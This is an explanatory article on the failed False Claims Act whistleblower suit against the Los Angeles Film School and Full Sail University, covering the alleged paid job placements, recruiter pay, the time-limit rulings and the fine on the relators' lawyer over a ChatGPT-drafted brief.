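# The Los Angeles Film School whistleblower suit and the brief written with ChatGPT

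## What happened, and the law needed to follow it

*United States ex rel. Phillips and Chaib v. Los Angeles Film School* (No. 2:24-cv-05214) was a whistleblower suit in the federal trial court for the Central District of California. Two former vice presidents of the school, a for-profit college in Hollywood, accused it of defrauding federal student aid programs. The suit failed before trial. Its last months drew attention because one of the two men had written a legal brief with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

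David Phillips had run the school's career development office, and Ben Chaib had run its admissions. They alleged that the school paid outside companies to hire its graduates for a few days at a time, which inflated its placement rate, the share of graduates counted as working in the field they trained for. On Friday 23 October 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld dismissed the suit with prejudice, which means that the two cannot bring the same claims again. TheWrap reported that he dismissed the claims because they were too old. In the same ruling, he separately fined their lawyer, Mark Kleiman, $5,000 for filing a brief that Phillips had drafted with ChatGPT and Kleiman had not checked. The fine applied only to Kleiman. It is harder to say whether the poor brief also contributed to the dismissal.

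This account of the October ruling relies on press reports. TheWrap, which covers the entertainment business, quoted the judge on Kleiman's conduct, while MyNewsLA's *Judge Tosses Suit Against LA Film School* (2026) took its quotation from Variety, which reported the news first. The two reports differ slightly, as TheWrap reported that the alleged conduct fell outside a six-year time limit and MyNewsLA reported that "much of" it did. For the earlier stages of the case, the parties' court filings are available and more reliable.

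### How a qui tam suit runs

Phillips and Chaib sued under the False Claims Act, the US law that makes anyone who knowingly obtains federal money by false claims liable for triple damages and penalties. The government can sue under the Act itself, or a private person, called a relator, can sue in its name for a share of any recovery. A relator's suit is called a qui tam suit. The federal money here was mainly student grants and loans under Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965, along with veterans' education benefits. A school that wants Title IV aid must promise the Department of Education that it will follow the program's rules, and the relators alleged that the film school collected the money while breaking them.

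Because the relator is suing over public money, the government reviews the case first. The relator files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public and the defendant, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The *First Amended Complaint for Violations of the Federal False Claims Act* (2025), by the relators' law firm, Kleiman / Rajaram, dates that disclosure to about 14 May 2024. The firm filed the original *Complaint for Violations of the Federal False Claims Act* (2024) five weeks later, on 20 June.

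The seal lasts at least 60 days by statute, and judges often extend it. During that time, government lawyers can question the relator and collect documents without alerting the defendant. The government then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the suit. The US Department of Justice announced that the government had intervened in a student-aid case against Study Across the Pond, a recruiter of American students for foreign colleges. The government can also take over part of a case. In *United States of America et al v. Stevens-Henager College, Inc et al*, another suit against for-profit colleges, it pursued some claims and the relators pursued others in their own complaint. If the government does not intervene at all, the relator may continue alone.

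On 6 May 2025, after the case had been under seal for ten and a half months, the government filed a notice with the court. The two sides described that notice differently in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that Kleiman / Rajaram and the school's lawyers filed together in September. The school's side said the government had declined to intervene. The relators called this a misrepresentation and quoted the notice, in which government lawyers wrote that their investigation was incomplete and that they were "not able to decide, as of the Court's deadline, whether to proceed". Yet the procedural history that both sides submitted in the same document describes the government as having declined.

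The difference between refusing to join and being "not able to decide" affected appearances more than the course of the case, because a refusal can look like a judgment on the merits. The court ordered the complaint unsealed that same day. Either way, the relators could serve it on the defendants and had to pursue the suit without the government's lawyers. The government could still have asked to join later if it showed good cause.

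The relator's reward also depends on intervention. Under the Act, a relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if the relator wins or settles it alone. If the government takes over a suit based mainly on information that was already public, the relator can receive no more than 10 percent. The sums are sometimes modest. Christopher Wargo, a former chief operating officer and compliance officer of American Higher Education Development Corp., received $227,150 from the settlement of a student-aid suit, according to the US Department of Justice.

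Phillips and Chaib gave far larger figures in the joint report, estimating the government's loss at more than $60 million before tripling. Tripling $60 million gives $180 million, and a 25 to 30 percent share of that would have been $45 million to $54 million, before adding the penalties for each false claim. The school's lawyers offered no figure and contended that neither the relators nor the United States was entitled to any relief.

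### What a motion to dismiss tests

The case ended on a motion to dismiss, before damages were measured. In this motion, a defendant asks the court to end a suit because the complaint, even if true, gives no valid or timely claim. The judge hears no witnesses. Under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as the Supreme Court has read it since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the judge assumes that the complaint's factual statements are true, disregards bare legal conclusions, and considers whether the remaining facts make it plausible that the defendant is liable. A defendant can also win at this stage if the dates in the complaint show that the plaintiff sued too late. A dismissal therefore does not settle whether the alleged events happened. The film school denied the fraud, and no judge or jury has decided whether it took place.

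Fraud claims face a stricter standard. Rule 9(b) requires a plaintiff to "state with particularity" the circumstances of the fraud. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, that means the who, what, when, where and how. A complaint there must describe the scheme in detail and give reliable signs that someone submitted false claims to the government, but the relator does not have to produce a false invoice.

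Some relators fail this test by guessing. In October 2025, another judge in the Los Angeles federal court's district dismissed a suit over a golf club's pandemic loan because the claim that the club had not needed the money was "speculative", according to Bloomberg Government's *California Golf Club Gets Dismissal of PPP False Claims Lawsuit* (2025). Other relators accuse several defendants as a group without showing what each one did. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (2025) describes a drug-patent suit that a federal court in northern California rejected for this reason. Judge Blumenfeld found a similar fault in the film school suit when he first dismissed it, in March 2026. According to FOX 35's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit accusing Full Sail University of student fraud*, the relators had not separated the acts of the Los Angeles school from those of Full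 Sail University, its sister school in Florida.

Knowledge and intent are a partial exception, since an outsider can rarely document what someone else was thinking. A plaintiff may plead them in general terms, but vague or conclusory statements are not enough. In February 2026 a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a kickback suit against Philips Respironics, a maker of breathing machines, because the third version of the relator's complaint was still vague and conclusory about what the company knew. Sidley's *Court Grants Motion to Dismiss FCA Claim for Failure Adequately to Plead* (2026) calls that outcome rare.

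These requirements are harder to meet because discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, often doesn't start until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. The film school's lawyers planned to ask the judge to pause discovery until then. In the joint report they quoted an earlier decision of the same court, under which a plaintiff should not "use an inadequate complaint to get a foot in the door". The relators did not intend to object. They had been senior insiders, with about twelve years each at the school, but they had to plead the fraud from what they already knew and the evidence they already had. Both sides asked for a trial date of 23 March 2027, but the case ended before then.

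### Second chances and final dismissals

A judge who finds a complaint inadequate must also decide whether the plaintiff may try again. Dismissal with leave to amend allows a corrected complaint. Under the federal rules, judges should give that leave freely when justice requires it, and a common reason for refusing is that no correction would help. Missing detail can often be supplied, and the golf club's accuser got permission to amend. More detail can't fix a claim based on events that are too old, though a plaintiff may be able to add newer ones. Plaintiffs also don't get unlimited chances. On 10 March 2026, a judge in the same district, the Central District of California, dismissed the second amended complaint in *Ford Motor Company v. Steve B. Mikhov et al* (2026) without leave to amend.

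A plaintiff whose suit is dismissed with prejudice cannot bring the same claims again, but can still appeal. In a qui tam suit, the relator sues on the government's behalf, so a judge can bar the relator while leaving the government free to sue. This happened in Utah in September 2025, in a suit against the hospital group Intermountain Healthcare in which the relator had unwittingly passed on an expert report containing material fabricated by AI. Giampetruzzi, Montes and Mavromatis (2025) note in *Dismissal of False Claims Act Lawsuit Tainted by Expert's AI Hallucinations* that the dismissal was with prejudice to the relator and without prejudice to the United States. Neither TheWrap nor MyNewsLA reported whether Judge Blumenfeld's October dismissal also left the government free to sue.

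The March dismissal did not close the case. By April the relators were opposing another motion to dismiss, and they filed the brief that Phillips had drafted with ChatGPT. An opposition brief is the plaintiff's written answer to a motion to dismiss. It depends on citations, which are references to earlier court decisions precise enough for a reader to look them up. A citation supports a legal argument by showing that another court, perhaps one whose rulings the judge must follow, has already decided the point. Judges and their clerks can check citations, but they cannot research every case from scratch, so they rely on the lawyer who signed the brief to have read the decisions it cites.

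### Timeline

Sources disagree on two dates in the case. Full Sail University (2026), in a press statement, dated the first dismissal to 12 March, while Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm on the defence side, dated it to 9 March. Republic Report's *Ex-Executives Sue Los Angeles Film School and Full Sail U. for Fraud* (2025) put the unsealing in late September 2025. The joint report dates the court's unsealing order to 6 May, and TheWrap's *Los Angeles Film School Made Thousands of Fake Jobs for Grads* also gives May, so the earlier date is very likely right.

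| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Phillips and Chaib file their complaint under seal. |
| 6 May 2025 | The government gives notice that it is not taking over the suit at that point, and the court orders the complaint unsealed. |
| 14 October 2025 | The relators file an amended complaint, 61 pages long against the original 45. |
| 9 or 12 March 2026 | Judge Blumenfeld dismisses the suit for the first time. |
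| April 2026 | Kleiman files the opposition brief that Phillips drafted with ChatGPT. |
| 23 October 2026 | Judge Blumenfeld dismisses the suit with prejudice and, separately, fines Kleiman $5,000. |

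## What the two executives alleged, and how the school answered

Phillips and Chaib accused the film school of two schemes that, by their own account, they had helped to run. Phillips had worked for about 20 years as an agent, manager and producer before the school hired him in mid-2010 to find jobs for its graduates. Chaib joined in 2009 after managing sales at other for-profit colleges, including the University of Phoenix and Kaplan University. Both sat on the small executive team that met every week to run the school, so they knew much of what they described at first hand. Some of the most damaging messages they quoted were their own. Their fullest account is the amended complaint that Kleiman / Rajaram filed in October 2025. The school denied their allegations.

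### The schools and their owners

The suit named two schools and three people. Full Sail University, in Winter Park, Florida, is much larger than the film school, with about 9,000 students on campus and about 10,000 online. James "Bill" Heavener, the film school's chief executive, owned both schools with a group of partners. Diana Derycz-Kessler and her husband, Paul Kessler, had bought the film school in 2001 and sold three quarters of it to Heavener's group two years later. She stayed on as its president and chief executive until July 2017. Paul Kessler became a major investor in Wizard World, an entertainment company that, according to the relators, financed some of the fake jobs.

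The relators described the film school and Full Sail as one business. They alleged that the film school's paychecks came from Florida, that executives moved between the schools, and that staff on the Full Sail campus ran both schools' online programs. In the joint report, the defense answered that each school had its own corporate structure and regulatory approvals. The defense also disclosed that Heavener, two partners and their family trusts held most of the companies that owned both schools.

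The link mattered because both relators had worked for the Los Angeles school, while Full Sail received more than four times as much federal money. Their evidence about Full Sail's placements was thin. They pointed to a media company that had space on the Florida campus and employed graduates there. They also alleged that Full Sail had attracted another company on similar terms, but made this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it but did not know it first-hand.

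### Where the 70 percent benchmark comes from

The federal statute that the relators cited requires "a program of training to prepare students for gainful employment in a recognized profession", and that wording contains no percentage. TheWrap's *LA Film School Whistleblower Lawsuit Thrown Out After Plaintiffs Use ChatGPT* conflates two rules when it says that a college must prove at least 70 percent of its graduates find work in their field to qualify for federal student aid. TheWrap had reported the same thing a year earlier.

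The 70 percent figure is an accreditor's standard. An accreditor is a private body that vouches for a school's quality, and a school that loses its accreditation risks losing federal aid. Republic Report attributed the figure to the film school's accreditor, the Accrediting Commission of Career Schools and Colleges (ACCSC), and Variety also called it an accreditation benchmark. The relators attributed it to accreditors and to California's regulator of private colleges, but the California statute they quoted only defines which graduates count as employed.

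The school's own figures support this reading. The Los Angeles Film School reported to California that 27 of the 100 audio production graduates available for work in 2018 had found jobs in the field, and 18 of 93, or 19 percent, in 2019. In a later filing, the school gave rates of 37 percent for 2023 and 53 percent for 2024 in one of its programs. A flat federal rule of 70 percent would be hard to reconcile with these rates, because federal money kept coming and ACCSC renewed the school's accreditation in 2023 for five years, the longest term available.

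Those low rates resemble the relators' claim that only about 20 percent of graduates could find such work unaided. They don't prove that the school had lied to ACCSC earlier, since California may count placements differently. The forms also help the defense a little, because they have a space for students to initial the figures, so by then the school was showing applicants its poor placement rates.

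The distinction also affects the legal case because a relator must show that a falsehood was material, meaning it could have influenced the government's decision to pay. A false report to an accreditor reaches the government only indirectly, so the relators had to explain how it led to federal payments.

The relators said the threat from accreditors was real. By their account, a different accreditor visited the school's recording program in February 2011 and found that only 19 to 21 percent of graduates were getting jobs. It gave the school time to improve and eventually withdrew its accreditation.

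### The alleged placement scheme

The relators alleged that executives then planned how to reach the 70 percent benchmark, estimating that 20 percent of graduates might find work on their own and that the school would have to "engineer gigs" for another 50 percent. Derycz-Kessler and Heavener allegedly had managers calculate how many placements each program still needed.

To get those placements, the school offered outside companies incentives, often cash. In September 2011, according to the amended complaint, it paid $55,000 to sponsor a 3D film festival in return for temporary work for 40 graduates. At other times it lent out its campus or the Ivar Theatre, which it leased. In August 2013 it promised a vendor $30,000 and five days in the theater, worth another $25,000, if the vendor would hire 100 graduates of the school's choosing.

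Some of the early payments allegedly went through a charity, the Greater Kansas City Community Foundation, to disguise their source. The foundation passed the money to other nonprofits, which hired the graduates. In March 2011 the director of one of these nonprofits, the Fender Music Foundation, emailed Phillips about a $16,000 payment from Kansas City and asked, "Was that from you all?"

The cost of a placement varied widely. The film festival cost the school $1,375 per graduate. In 2011, the school paid Entertainment Training Through Internships $13,000 for 98 placements, or about $133 each.

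The school decided which graduates got the jobs. It had to report on each group only once, 18 months after they finished, so it gained nothing from a job for anyone outside the current group. Companies that wanted capable staff objected. In June 2015 Skee TV, a production company, threatened to end its contract, complaining that the constant turnover brought "no value to our growth". Later that year Phillips insisted that Skee take whomever the school sent and use them only in supporting roles, so the company also had to hire its own camera operators and sound technicians.

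Most of the jobs lasted two days. The school needed to place 35 to 50 graduates a month, and the two executives alleged that it could not afford to pay for longer jobs. Graduates moved furniture, painted sets or controlled crowds, work that made little use of a degree in audio engineering or animation.

The school told federal auditors in 2017 that a regular job typically had to last at least a week to count in its records, but it accepted two days of self-employment. This difference explains why the school allegedly wanted every graduate to sign a form attesting to freelance work. California's rules accept a signed attestation as evidence of self-employment, but the relators argued that one obtained under pressure should not qualify.

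According to the relators, graduates who turned up for a two-day job learned that they would not be paid until they signed a form. On it, they declared that they were earning money from industry work and "taking steps toward building a client base". In 2012, a school adviser wrote of needing to be "sneaky" with one graduate, who was to sign everything on arrival and only then learn that there was no job.

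### Ivar Music Group and the 2017 audit

The largest arrangement involved George Grimaldi, a former Sony Music executive who owned a library of music for film and television. Heavener allegedly made a handshake deal with him in 2012, and the school agreed to spend $23,000 on a music publishing lab on campus. From 2013, the school paid Grimaldi's company, Heavy Harmony, $10,000 a month to hire 12 to 18 graduates for two-day jobs. A draft agreement set the pay at $25 an hour for up to eight hours. If the eight-hour limit covered both days, wages for 18 graduates would have totaled at most $3,600.

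Each week the school sent Grimaldi a list of names, and he hired everyone on it without an interview. In April 2014 Derycz-Kessler allegedly told him that Heavener wanted more distance between the school and the employer. Grimaldi then received the school's money through Ivar Music Group and paid the graduates through Next Level. The relators counted more than 550 graduates placed this way from 2013 to 2015.

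They put the school's total payments to such companies at nearly $1 million from 2010 to 2017. The payments listed in the same complaint add up to $991,406, but the list covers only 2014 to the spring of 2017. Either the total omits the earlier payments, including the festival money, or the relators gave the wrong dates for the total. Ivar Music Group accounted for $418,500 of the listed payments.

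Shortly before Department of Education auditors visited the school in May 2017, Heavener allegedly told Phillips and two other executives that there were no full-time jobs for audio graduates, and that the school would lose about a third of its business unless it could persuade the auditors to accept freelance work. The school assured the Department in writing that it had no agreements to pay employers for placing graduates. But less than four months earlier, according to the relators, Derycz-Kessler had signed a contract with a production company that specified how many graduates the company would hire and for how many days.

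The school also sent the Department a budget that left out Ivar Music Group. Its chief financial officer, Pam Payawal, allegedly told Phillips that Heavener had ordered this. The relators reproduced the list of the dozen vendors that remained, which includes Heavy Harmony. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the school avoided any mention of the Heavy Harmony arrangement. The list suggests that the auditors could see that the school paid outside companies, but not how much it paid the biggest one.

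The auditors interviewed Phillips, who later alleged that the school had told him to say nothing about Ivar or Full Sail. A month after the visit, Heavener moved him from his post to a consulting role. Phillips kept his salary, office and staff. Derycz-Kessler resigned in July.

Evidence of paid placements after that summer is sparse. The relators cited a 2019 message from Phillips about roughly 40 two-day jobs arranged through the Music Supervisors Guild. They also said a school employee told Grimaldi in May 2024 that similar deals were still going on. The scarcity of recent examples counted against them once the time limit became an issue.

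### The ban on paying recruiters by enrollment

Placement figures also helped the school recruit. Chaib reported that recruiters could repeat to applicants any placement rate the school had given ACCSC. They did not have to mention that the school had paid for many of the jobs, or that, according to an internal agenda, most graduates earned $5,000 a year or less in their field. Tuition and fees ran from $31,000 to $97,000 a program, according to Republic Report.

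Chaib's main allegation was about how the school paid those recruiters. Federal law forbids colleges that take Title IV aid from giving recruiters any "commission, bonus, or other incentive payment" for success in enrolling students. Congress imposed the ban because such payments had led colleges to enroll unqualified students, who then defaulted on federally backed loans at higher rates. Colleges may still pay recruiters salaries and give them merit raises, as long as neither is based even partly on enrollment numbers.

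Chaib alleged that Heavener hired him to build a pay plan that rewarded enrollment and to disguise it. The plan had five ranks, with salaries from $45,000 to $90,000. Recruiters moved up according to their "starts", the trade's word for enrollments. Starts were counted over six months, and a recruiter needed 60 for the first promotion and 105 for the last. Managers claimed to judge other skills too, but raises for those skills were at most 5 percent of salary, while a promotion added at least $10,000.

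In July 2011 the Department of Education withdrew its "safe harbors", pay practices that it had treated as acceptable. Chaib then reissued the plan without the enrollment targets but, he alleged, kept applying them. In 2015 he told Heavener that he would send recruiters' results by text message because "we do not want email asking for start numbers when considering compensation". His own message is good evidence that someone was hiding something.

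Overtime allegedly served the same purpose. Recruiters who met their quotas could work five extra hours a week at one and a half times their usual rate, and those who missed them lost the privilege.

A later plan rewarded enrollment less directly. In November 2015 the Department had said that it did not automatically prohibit pay linked to students' graduation, but would act if a school used such pay as cover for rewarding enrollment. From September 2017 the film school paid recruiters $150 for each student who completed an associate degree and $250 for each who completed a bachelor's degree. Only recruiters in "good standing" could collect. Those who missed their enrollment quota went onto an improvement plan and lost that status, so the bonus still depended on enrollment.

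Chaib also alleged that Heavener had him share the pay structure with Full Sail's sales directors, in discussions that began in 2011. The relators set out the film school's salary scale rank by rank but gave no comparable scale for Full Sail.

### The money at stake

Because a fake job or an improper bonus is not itself a claim for federal money, the relators relied on the promise each school made in return for Title IV aid. That promise is in the school's Program Participation Agreement, which includes the ban on incentive pay. When a school withdraws money, it certifies through an online system that it will spend the funds in line with that agreement. The relators argued that the schools' promises were false and that this made each withdrawal a false claim.

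Neither executive had worked in compliance or seen the agreements, so they inferred from the continued flow of student loans that each school had a current one. They also alleged, again on information and belief, that Derycz-Kessler had signed the film school's agreement or had someone else sign it.

The relators alleged that the film school received over $85 million a year in federal assistance, including more than $19 million in veterans' benefits, and that Full Sail received over $377 million. Department of Education data for 2023–24, cited by Republic Report, show $87 million for the film school, about 86 percent of its $101 million in total revenue, and $342 million for Full Sail, about 71 percent of its $481 million.

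The relators alleged that nearly all the federal funds received over at least the past ten years came from fraud. At $85 million a year, that would be $850 million for the film school alone. They estimated damages at $60 million, less than one year of the school's aid. They explained that a realistic figure depended on data held by the government, so the estimate was provisional.

### The school's answer

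The school's lawyers denied that anyone had knowingly submitted a false claim. They called the allegations ambiguous, speculative and too old. Their statement in the joint report did not discuss Ivar or the two-day jobs, although a planning document like this is not meant to contain a full reply. Full Sail told the Florida television station WFTV that it "fundamentally disagrees" with the allegations and looked forward to defeating them in court.

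The defendants' most substantial argument was that the government had already dealt with the matter. The Department of Education investigated the film school from 2017 to 2020 and settled with it in October 2020. Republic Report, which later obtained the agreement, reported that the school paid $999,286 and admitted no fault. The Department closed its investigation without issuing a final determination. The school promised to document graduates' employment and not to pay third parties to "provide or arrange for jobs or gigs" that it used to support its placement rates.

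The settlement's promise about jobs and gigs addresses the practice at the center of the relators' suit, so their description of the settlement as "entirely silent" about the alleged fraud is hard to accept. They had a better argument that the Department lacked information when it settled. If the school hid Ivar Music Group, the Department did not know about the largest of the payments. Judge Blumenfeld accepted part of this argument in March 2026, even as he dismissed the complaint. He found it plausible that the underlying fraud "was not sufficiently disclosed to the government", as FOX 35 reported. The settlement terms that Republic Report described also contain nothing about recruiter pay.

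The lawyers next argued that both men had signed away their right to sue. Chaib released his False Claims Act claims in a 2021 separation agreement, and Phillips released his in a 2023 settlement. Phillips had left in 2022, when, according to the school, it did not renew his contract. His lawyer then sent the school a demand letter that quoted his conversations with Heavener and the school's president, Tammy Elliott. Heavener and Elliott sued him for secretly recording them, Variety reported, and a court later dismissed the case. Chaib and Phillips replied that precedent from the Ninth Circuit appeals court invalidates releases that employers impose on whistleblowers. They added that Phillips's agreement released such claims only "to the extent permitted by law".

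Phillips and Chaib sued about a year after the 2023 settlement, and the school's lawyers called the suit "a campaign to extract additional money". The timing makes the accusation understandable, since both men had already reached agreements with the school and stood to gain far more from a successful qui tam suit. But Congress offers whistleblowers a share of the recovery to bring insiders forward, and a financial motive doesn't make an allegation false. The motive is a reason to give the contracts, payment records and emails more weight than the two men's recollections of private conversations.

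The Justice Department's absence was also useful to the defense. After the March dismissal, Full Sail University announced that the government had "reviewed the case and declined to join". That was firmer than the government's notice of May 2025, which left the question open. TheWrap and Variety also reported that the Department had chosen to stay out. Republic Report wrote that the Department "did not join the suit by the mandated deadline", which is closer to the notice. Even a plain refusal would have been weak evidence against the relators because, as they pointed out in the amended complaint, the government has filed statements supporting whistleblowers in recruiter-pay cases that it had declined to take over.

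## Why the claims were dismissed

Judge Blumenfeld dismissed the suit twice. In March 2026 he found that the relators had not described the fraud well enough. In October, after they had tried again, he found that much or all of the fraud was too old to sue over. The public accounts of both rulings come from news outlets and the winning side, and they leave out most of his reasoning. Some of it can be inferred from the statute, the complaint and earlier decisions.

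### The March ruling

In March the judge ruled on the amended complaint of October 2025. FOX 35 reported that he had a long list of objections, much of it about how the relators lumped the film school and Full Sail together. Each school signs its own agreement with the Department of Education and withdraws its own federal money, so a false claim by one school is not a false claim by the other. The relators had to show what each school had promised and how it had broken that promise.

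In the amended complaint, Kleiman / Rajaram often did not distinguish between the two schools. They wrote that "the same false claims schemes are operated at both locations" and attributed the monthly enrollment targets to both schools in a single sentence.

The whistleblowers had better evidence that the film school and Full Sail were closely connected. The film school had to submit its requests for funds to Full Sail, executives of both schools went on the same strategy retreats, and an outside investor, TA, put more than $150 million into the two schools. Before federal auditors interviewed Phillips in 2017, Heavener allegedly called him to a last-minute meeting, with the other owners on the telephone, to thank him and make sure he did not mention Full Sail, and afterwards first asked him whether Full Sail had come up. If this happened, the owners were anxious to hide the connection. But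 it doesn't show that Full Sail faked a job placement or paid recruiters per student enrolled, and Rule 9(b) requires a complaint to give details of the fraud itself.

The relators gave far more detail about the Los Angeles school, including vendors, sums and dates, yet the judge dismissed those claims too. FOX 35 reported that the claims lacked specificity but did not say which part of them did. It was most likely the part connecting a fake job to a false claim for money. The relators could list the school's payments to Ivar Music Group to the dollar, but they had not seen the federal agreement that the school allegedly broke.

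The schools also argued that some of the alleged conduct was not against the rules. According to FOX 35, the judge noted that they made this argument about the placement rates and the non-monetary "perks" for recruiters, and did not dispute that these things had happened. This was not an admission, because a defendant who moves to dismiss has to argue as if the complaint were true.

The relators had a fair reply about the perks, which included private offices and a looser dress code. Department regulations define an incentive payment as money or "something of value" other than a salary, and a private office might qualify.

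The claims about placement rates were harder to support, because the 70 percent benchmark came from the accreditor. The relators cited a federal rule that treats a misleading statement to an accreditor as misrepresentation, just like one to a student, and a statute that lets the Secretary of Education suspend a school for substantial misrepresentation. They also quoted the 2025 version of a rule against counting graduates as employed when they are "in employment subsidized by the institution", which closely matches the alleged scheme. But most of the jobs dated from 2011 to 2017, and a school is bound only by the rules in force at the time. FOX 35 did not report whether the judge accepted the schools' argument.

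The two dates given for the ruling, 9 and 12 March, may belong to separate orders. Paul Hastings gave the 9 March date when it reported the decision on a motion by its clients, former affiliates of the film school and probably the Kesslers. The difference doesn't affect anything later in the case.

### The releases, and what the government knew

FOX 35 gave no context for the judge's remark that the fraud was plausibly "not sufficiently disclosed to the government". The judge was presumably responding to an argument from the schools, since two of the defenses available to them depended on what other people already knew.

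One ground for dismissal was the public-disclosure bar. Under the Act, courts must dismiss a qui tam suit that repeats allegations already made public in the news media or in certain federal hearings, reports and investigations, unless the relator is an original source of the information. Crowell's *FCA Complaint Based on PPP Information Pulled from PandemicOversight.gov Website Barred* (2024) describes a suit that failed on this ground. The relator had used information from a government website to accuse a mortgage lender of making false statements to get a pandemic loan, and a federal court in eastern California dismissed the allegations in August 2024.

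Phillips and Chaib had anticipated this defense, pleading that nobody had publicly disclosed the fraud and that, if somebody had, each of them was an original source. But the judge wrote about disclosure to the government, and in the Ninth Circuit, privately telling an agency something does not count as public disclosure. The Department's 2020 settlement with the school was also hard to find. Republic Report did not obtain a copy until December 2025, and its records request had still produced nothing by then.

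His wording better fits the schools' other defense, that Chaib had released his False Claims Act claims in 2021 and Phillips had released his in 2023. In the Ninth Circuit, whether such a release is enforceable depends on what the government knew.

Once a relator has filed suit, the case can end by agreement only if the court and the Attorney General consent in writing. That rule doesn't cover a release signed before a suit is filed, so the appeals court had to decide when to enforce one. In *United States ex rel. Green v. Northrop* (1995), a former employee of the aircraft maker had settled a dispute over his dismissal, signed a general release and then filed a qui tam suit. The government learned of the alleged fraud only because he sued. The court refused to enforce the release. It reasoned that if employers could buy such claims before the government heard of them, insiders would have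 less incentive to come forward, and the government might never learn of its losses.

Two years later, in *United States ex rel. Hall v. Teledyne Wah Chang Albany* (1997), the same court enforced a release. The government had known of the employee's allegations and investigated them before he settled with his employer, a metals company in Oregon. The public no longer needed his suit to expose the fraud, so the court followed the ordinary policy of holding people to their settlements.

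The film school case falls between these two decisions. By the time Chaib and Phillips signed, the Department of Education had investigated the school for three years and settled with it, which resembles *Hall*. But the relators alleged that the school had hidden its largest vendor from the investigators. If so, the Department could not have investigated that vendor, and the reasoning of *Green* would apply. The judge had to take the relators' account as true, and if his remark did concern the releases, he found that account strong enough to keep the two men in the case for the time being. The school could have used the Department's files to challenge the account later.

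The clause that limited Phillips's release to what the law permitted added little, since no release can do more than that.

### The time limits

The relators filed a new version of the complaint within weeks, and by April the defendants had moved to dismiss that one too. Press reports do not describe what the relators changed. To meet the March objections, they needed to state what each school had certified, when, and why the certification was false. Adding detail was also risky, because their best-documented events were among their oldest.

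Under the False Claims Act (31 U.S.C. § 3731(b)), a plaintiff must sue within six years of the violation or within three years of when the responsible federal official knew, or reasonably should have known, the material facts. The later deadline applies, but it can't be more than ten years after the violation.

The clerk stamped the original *Complaint for Violations of the Federal False Claims Act* on 20 June 2024. The suit could cover violations since 20 June 2018 under the six-year limit. It could cover violations since 20 June 2014 under the three-year limit if the responsible official neither knew nor had reason to know the material facts before 20 June 2021. An amended complaint keeps the original filing date if it concerns the same conduct. A claim about different conduct, added in the spring of 2026, would have covered violations only since the spring of 2020 under the six-year limit.

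Set against the conduct that the relators had described by October 2025, the two limits give very different results:

| Alleged conduct | Six-year limit (back to 20 June 2018) | Three-year limit, if available (back to 20 June 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Film festival, theater and early music deals, 2011–2013 | Too old | Too old |
| Listed payments to vendors, 2014 to spring 2017 | Too old | Mostly in time |
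| Recruiters' results sent by text message, 2015 | Too old | In time |
| Graduation bonuses for recruiters, from September 2017 | In time from June 2018, if they continued | In time |
| Two-day jobs through the Music Supervisors Guild, 2019 | In time | In time |

Every payment in the relators' list, $991,406 in all, fell outside the six-year limit. The violation, however, is the false claim for money, which can come later than the conduct that makes it false. Reports were due 18 months after each group finished, so a graduate who finished in January 2017 and worked for two days that April would have appeared in a report due in July 2018, a few weeks inside the limit. A few of the last paid jobs may therefore have supported false reports that were recent enough to sue over.

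The relators argued more broadly that the school's broken promises tainted every withdrawal of federal money. At $85 million a year, the school would have drawn about $510 million in the six years before they sued. No time limit could have ended the whole suit under that theory. But the relators still had to show that the school was breaking its promises when it made those later withdrawals, and proof of paid jobs in 2014 is weak evidence about a withdrawal in 2020.

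The relators knew that some of their story was too old. In the joint report of September 2025, Kleiman / Rajaram listed as an issue for the court whether the relators could use acts "beyond the statute of limitations" as evidence of motive, intent or plan. The rules of evidence often allow older acts to help prove a newer violation, but the relators would still have to prove that newer violation. They also expected to call witnesses about graduates over a nine-year period, longer than the six-year limit could cover. The school's lawyers put the time bar first on their list of issues.

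### Whether the three-year limit could have saved the older claims

Until 2019, the three-year limit would not have helped Phillips and Chaib. The Ninth Circuit had held in *United States ex rel. Hyatt v. Northrop* (1996) that in a relator's suit the three years began when the relator learned the facts. Both men knew about most of the alleged conduct as it happened, because they had helped carry it out.

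The Supreme Court changed this in *Cochise Consultancy v. United States ex rel. Hunt* (2019). Billy Joe Hunt had accused two military contractors of fraud over a security contract in Iraq that ended in early 2007. He told federal agents about it in an interview on 30 November 2010 and sued on 27 November 2013, more than six years after the fraud but just under three years after the interview. The Court held unanimously that relators may use the three-year limit even when the government stays out of the case, and that a relator is not the official whose knowledge starts the three years. An insider who has known about a fraud for years can therefore still sue if the government does not know about it and the ten years have not run out.

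The Department of Education's investigation, which ended with the October 2020 settlement, was the harder problem for Phillips and Chaib. If the responsible official knew the material facts by then, the three-year limit expired by October 2023, about eight months before the relators sued. Even with that deadline, Phillips could still have sued in time when he settled with the school, about a year before the suit.

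When the three years began depends largely on who counts as what the statute calls "the official of the United States charged with responsibility to act in the circumstances". In *Cochise* the government argued that this meant the Attorney General or a delegate, and the Court left the point open. Several trial courts have agreed with the government, reasoning that only the Justice Department can decide to bring such a suit. If they are right, an investigation by the Department of Education did not by itself start the three years. The Justice Department received the relators' written disclosure in May 2024, so unless it had learned enough earlier, the three years had not expired when they filed.

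If the knowledge of education officials counts, the alleged deception matters, because officials who believed the school's written assurance and a budget that left out Ivar Music Group would not have known the central facts. But the statute also covers what they reasonably should have known, which is a harder test for a relator to pass. Officials could still see from the vendor list that the school was paying outside companies, and it is hard to see why they would have banned paid "jobs or gigs" in the 2020 settlement unless they suspected the practice.

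The school had the stronger argument on the placements if education officials' knowledge counts. The relators had a stronger case on recruiter pay, because the reported settlement terms do not cover it and nothing public suggests that investigators had found the alleged quotas. A judge could have reached a different conclusion on each scheme.

The March remark about disclosure is consistent with the October ruling. The government may have known too little about the fraud for the releases to bind the relators, but enough that it should have asked more questions. Yet the relators relied on the same fact for both arguments, that the school had kept the fraud from the Department. The judge found this plausible in March and would have needed some reason to give it less weight in October.

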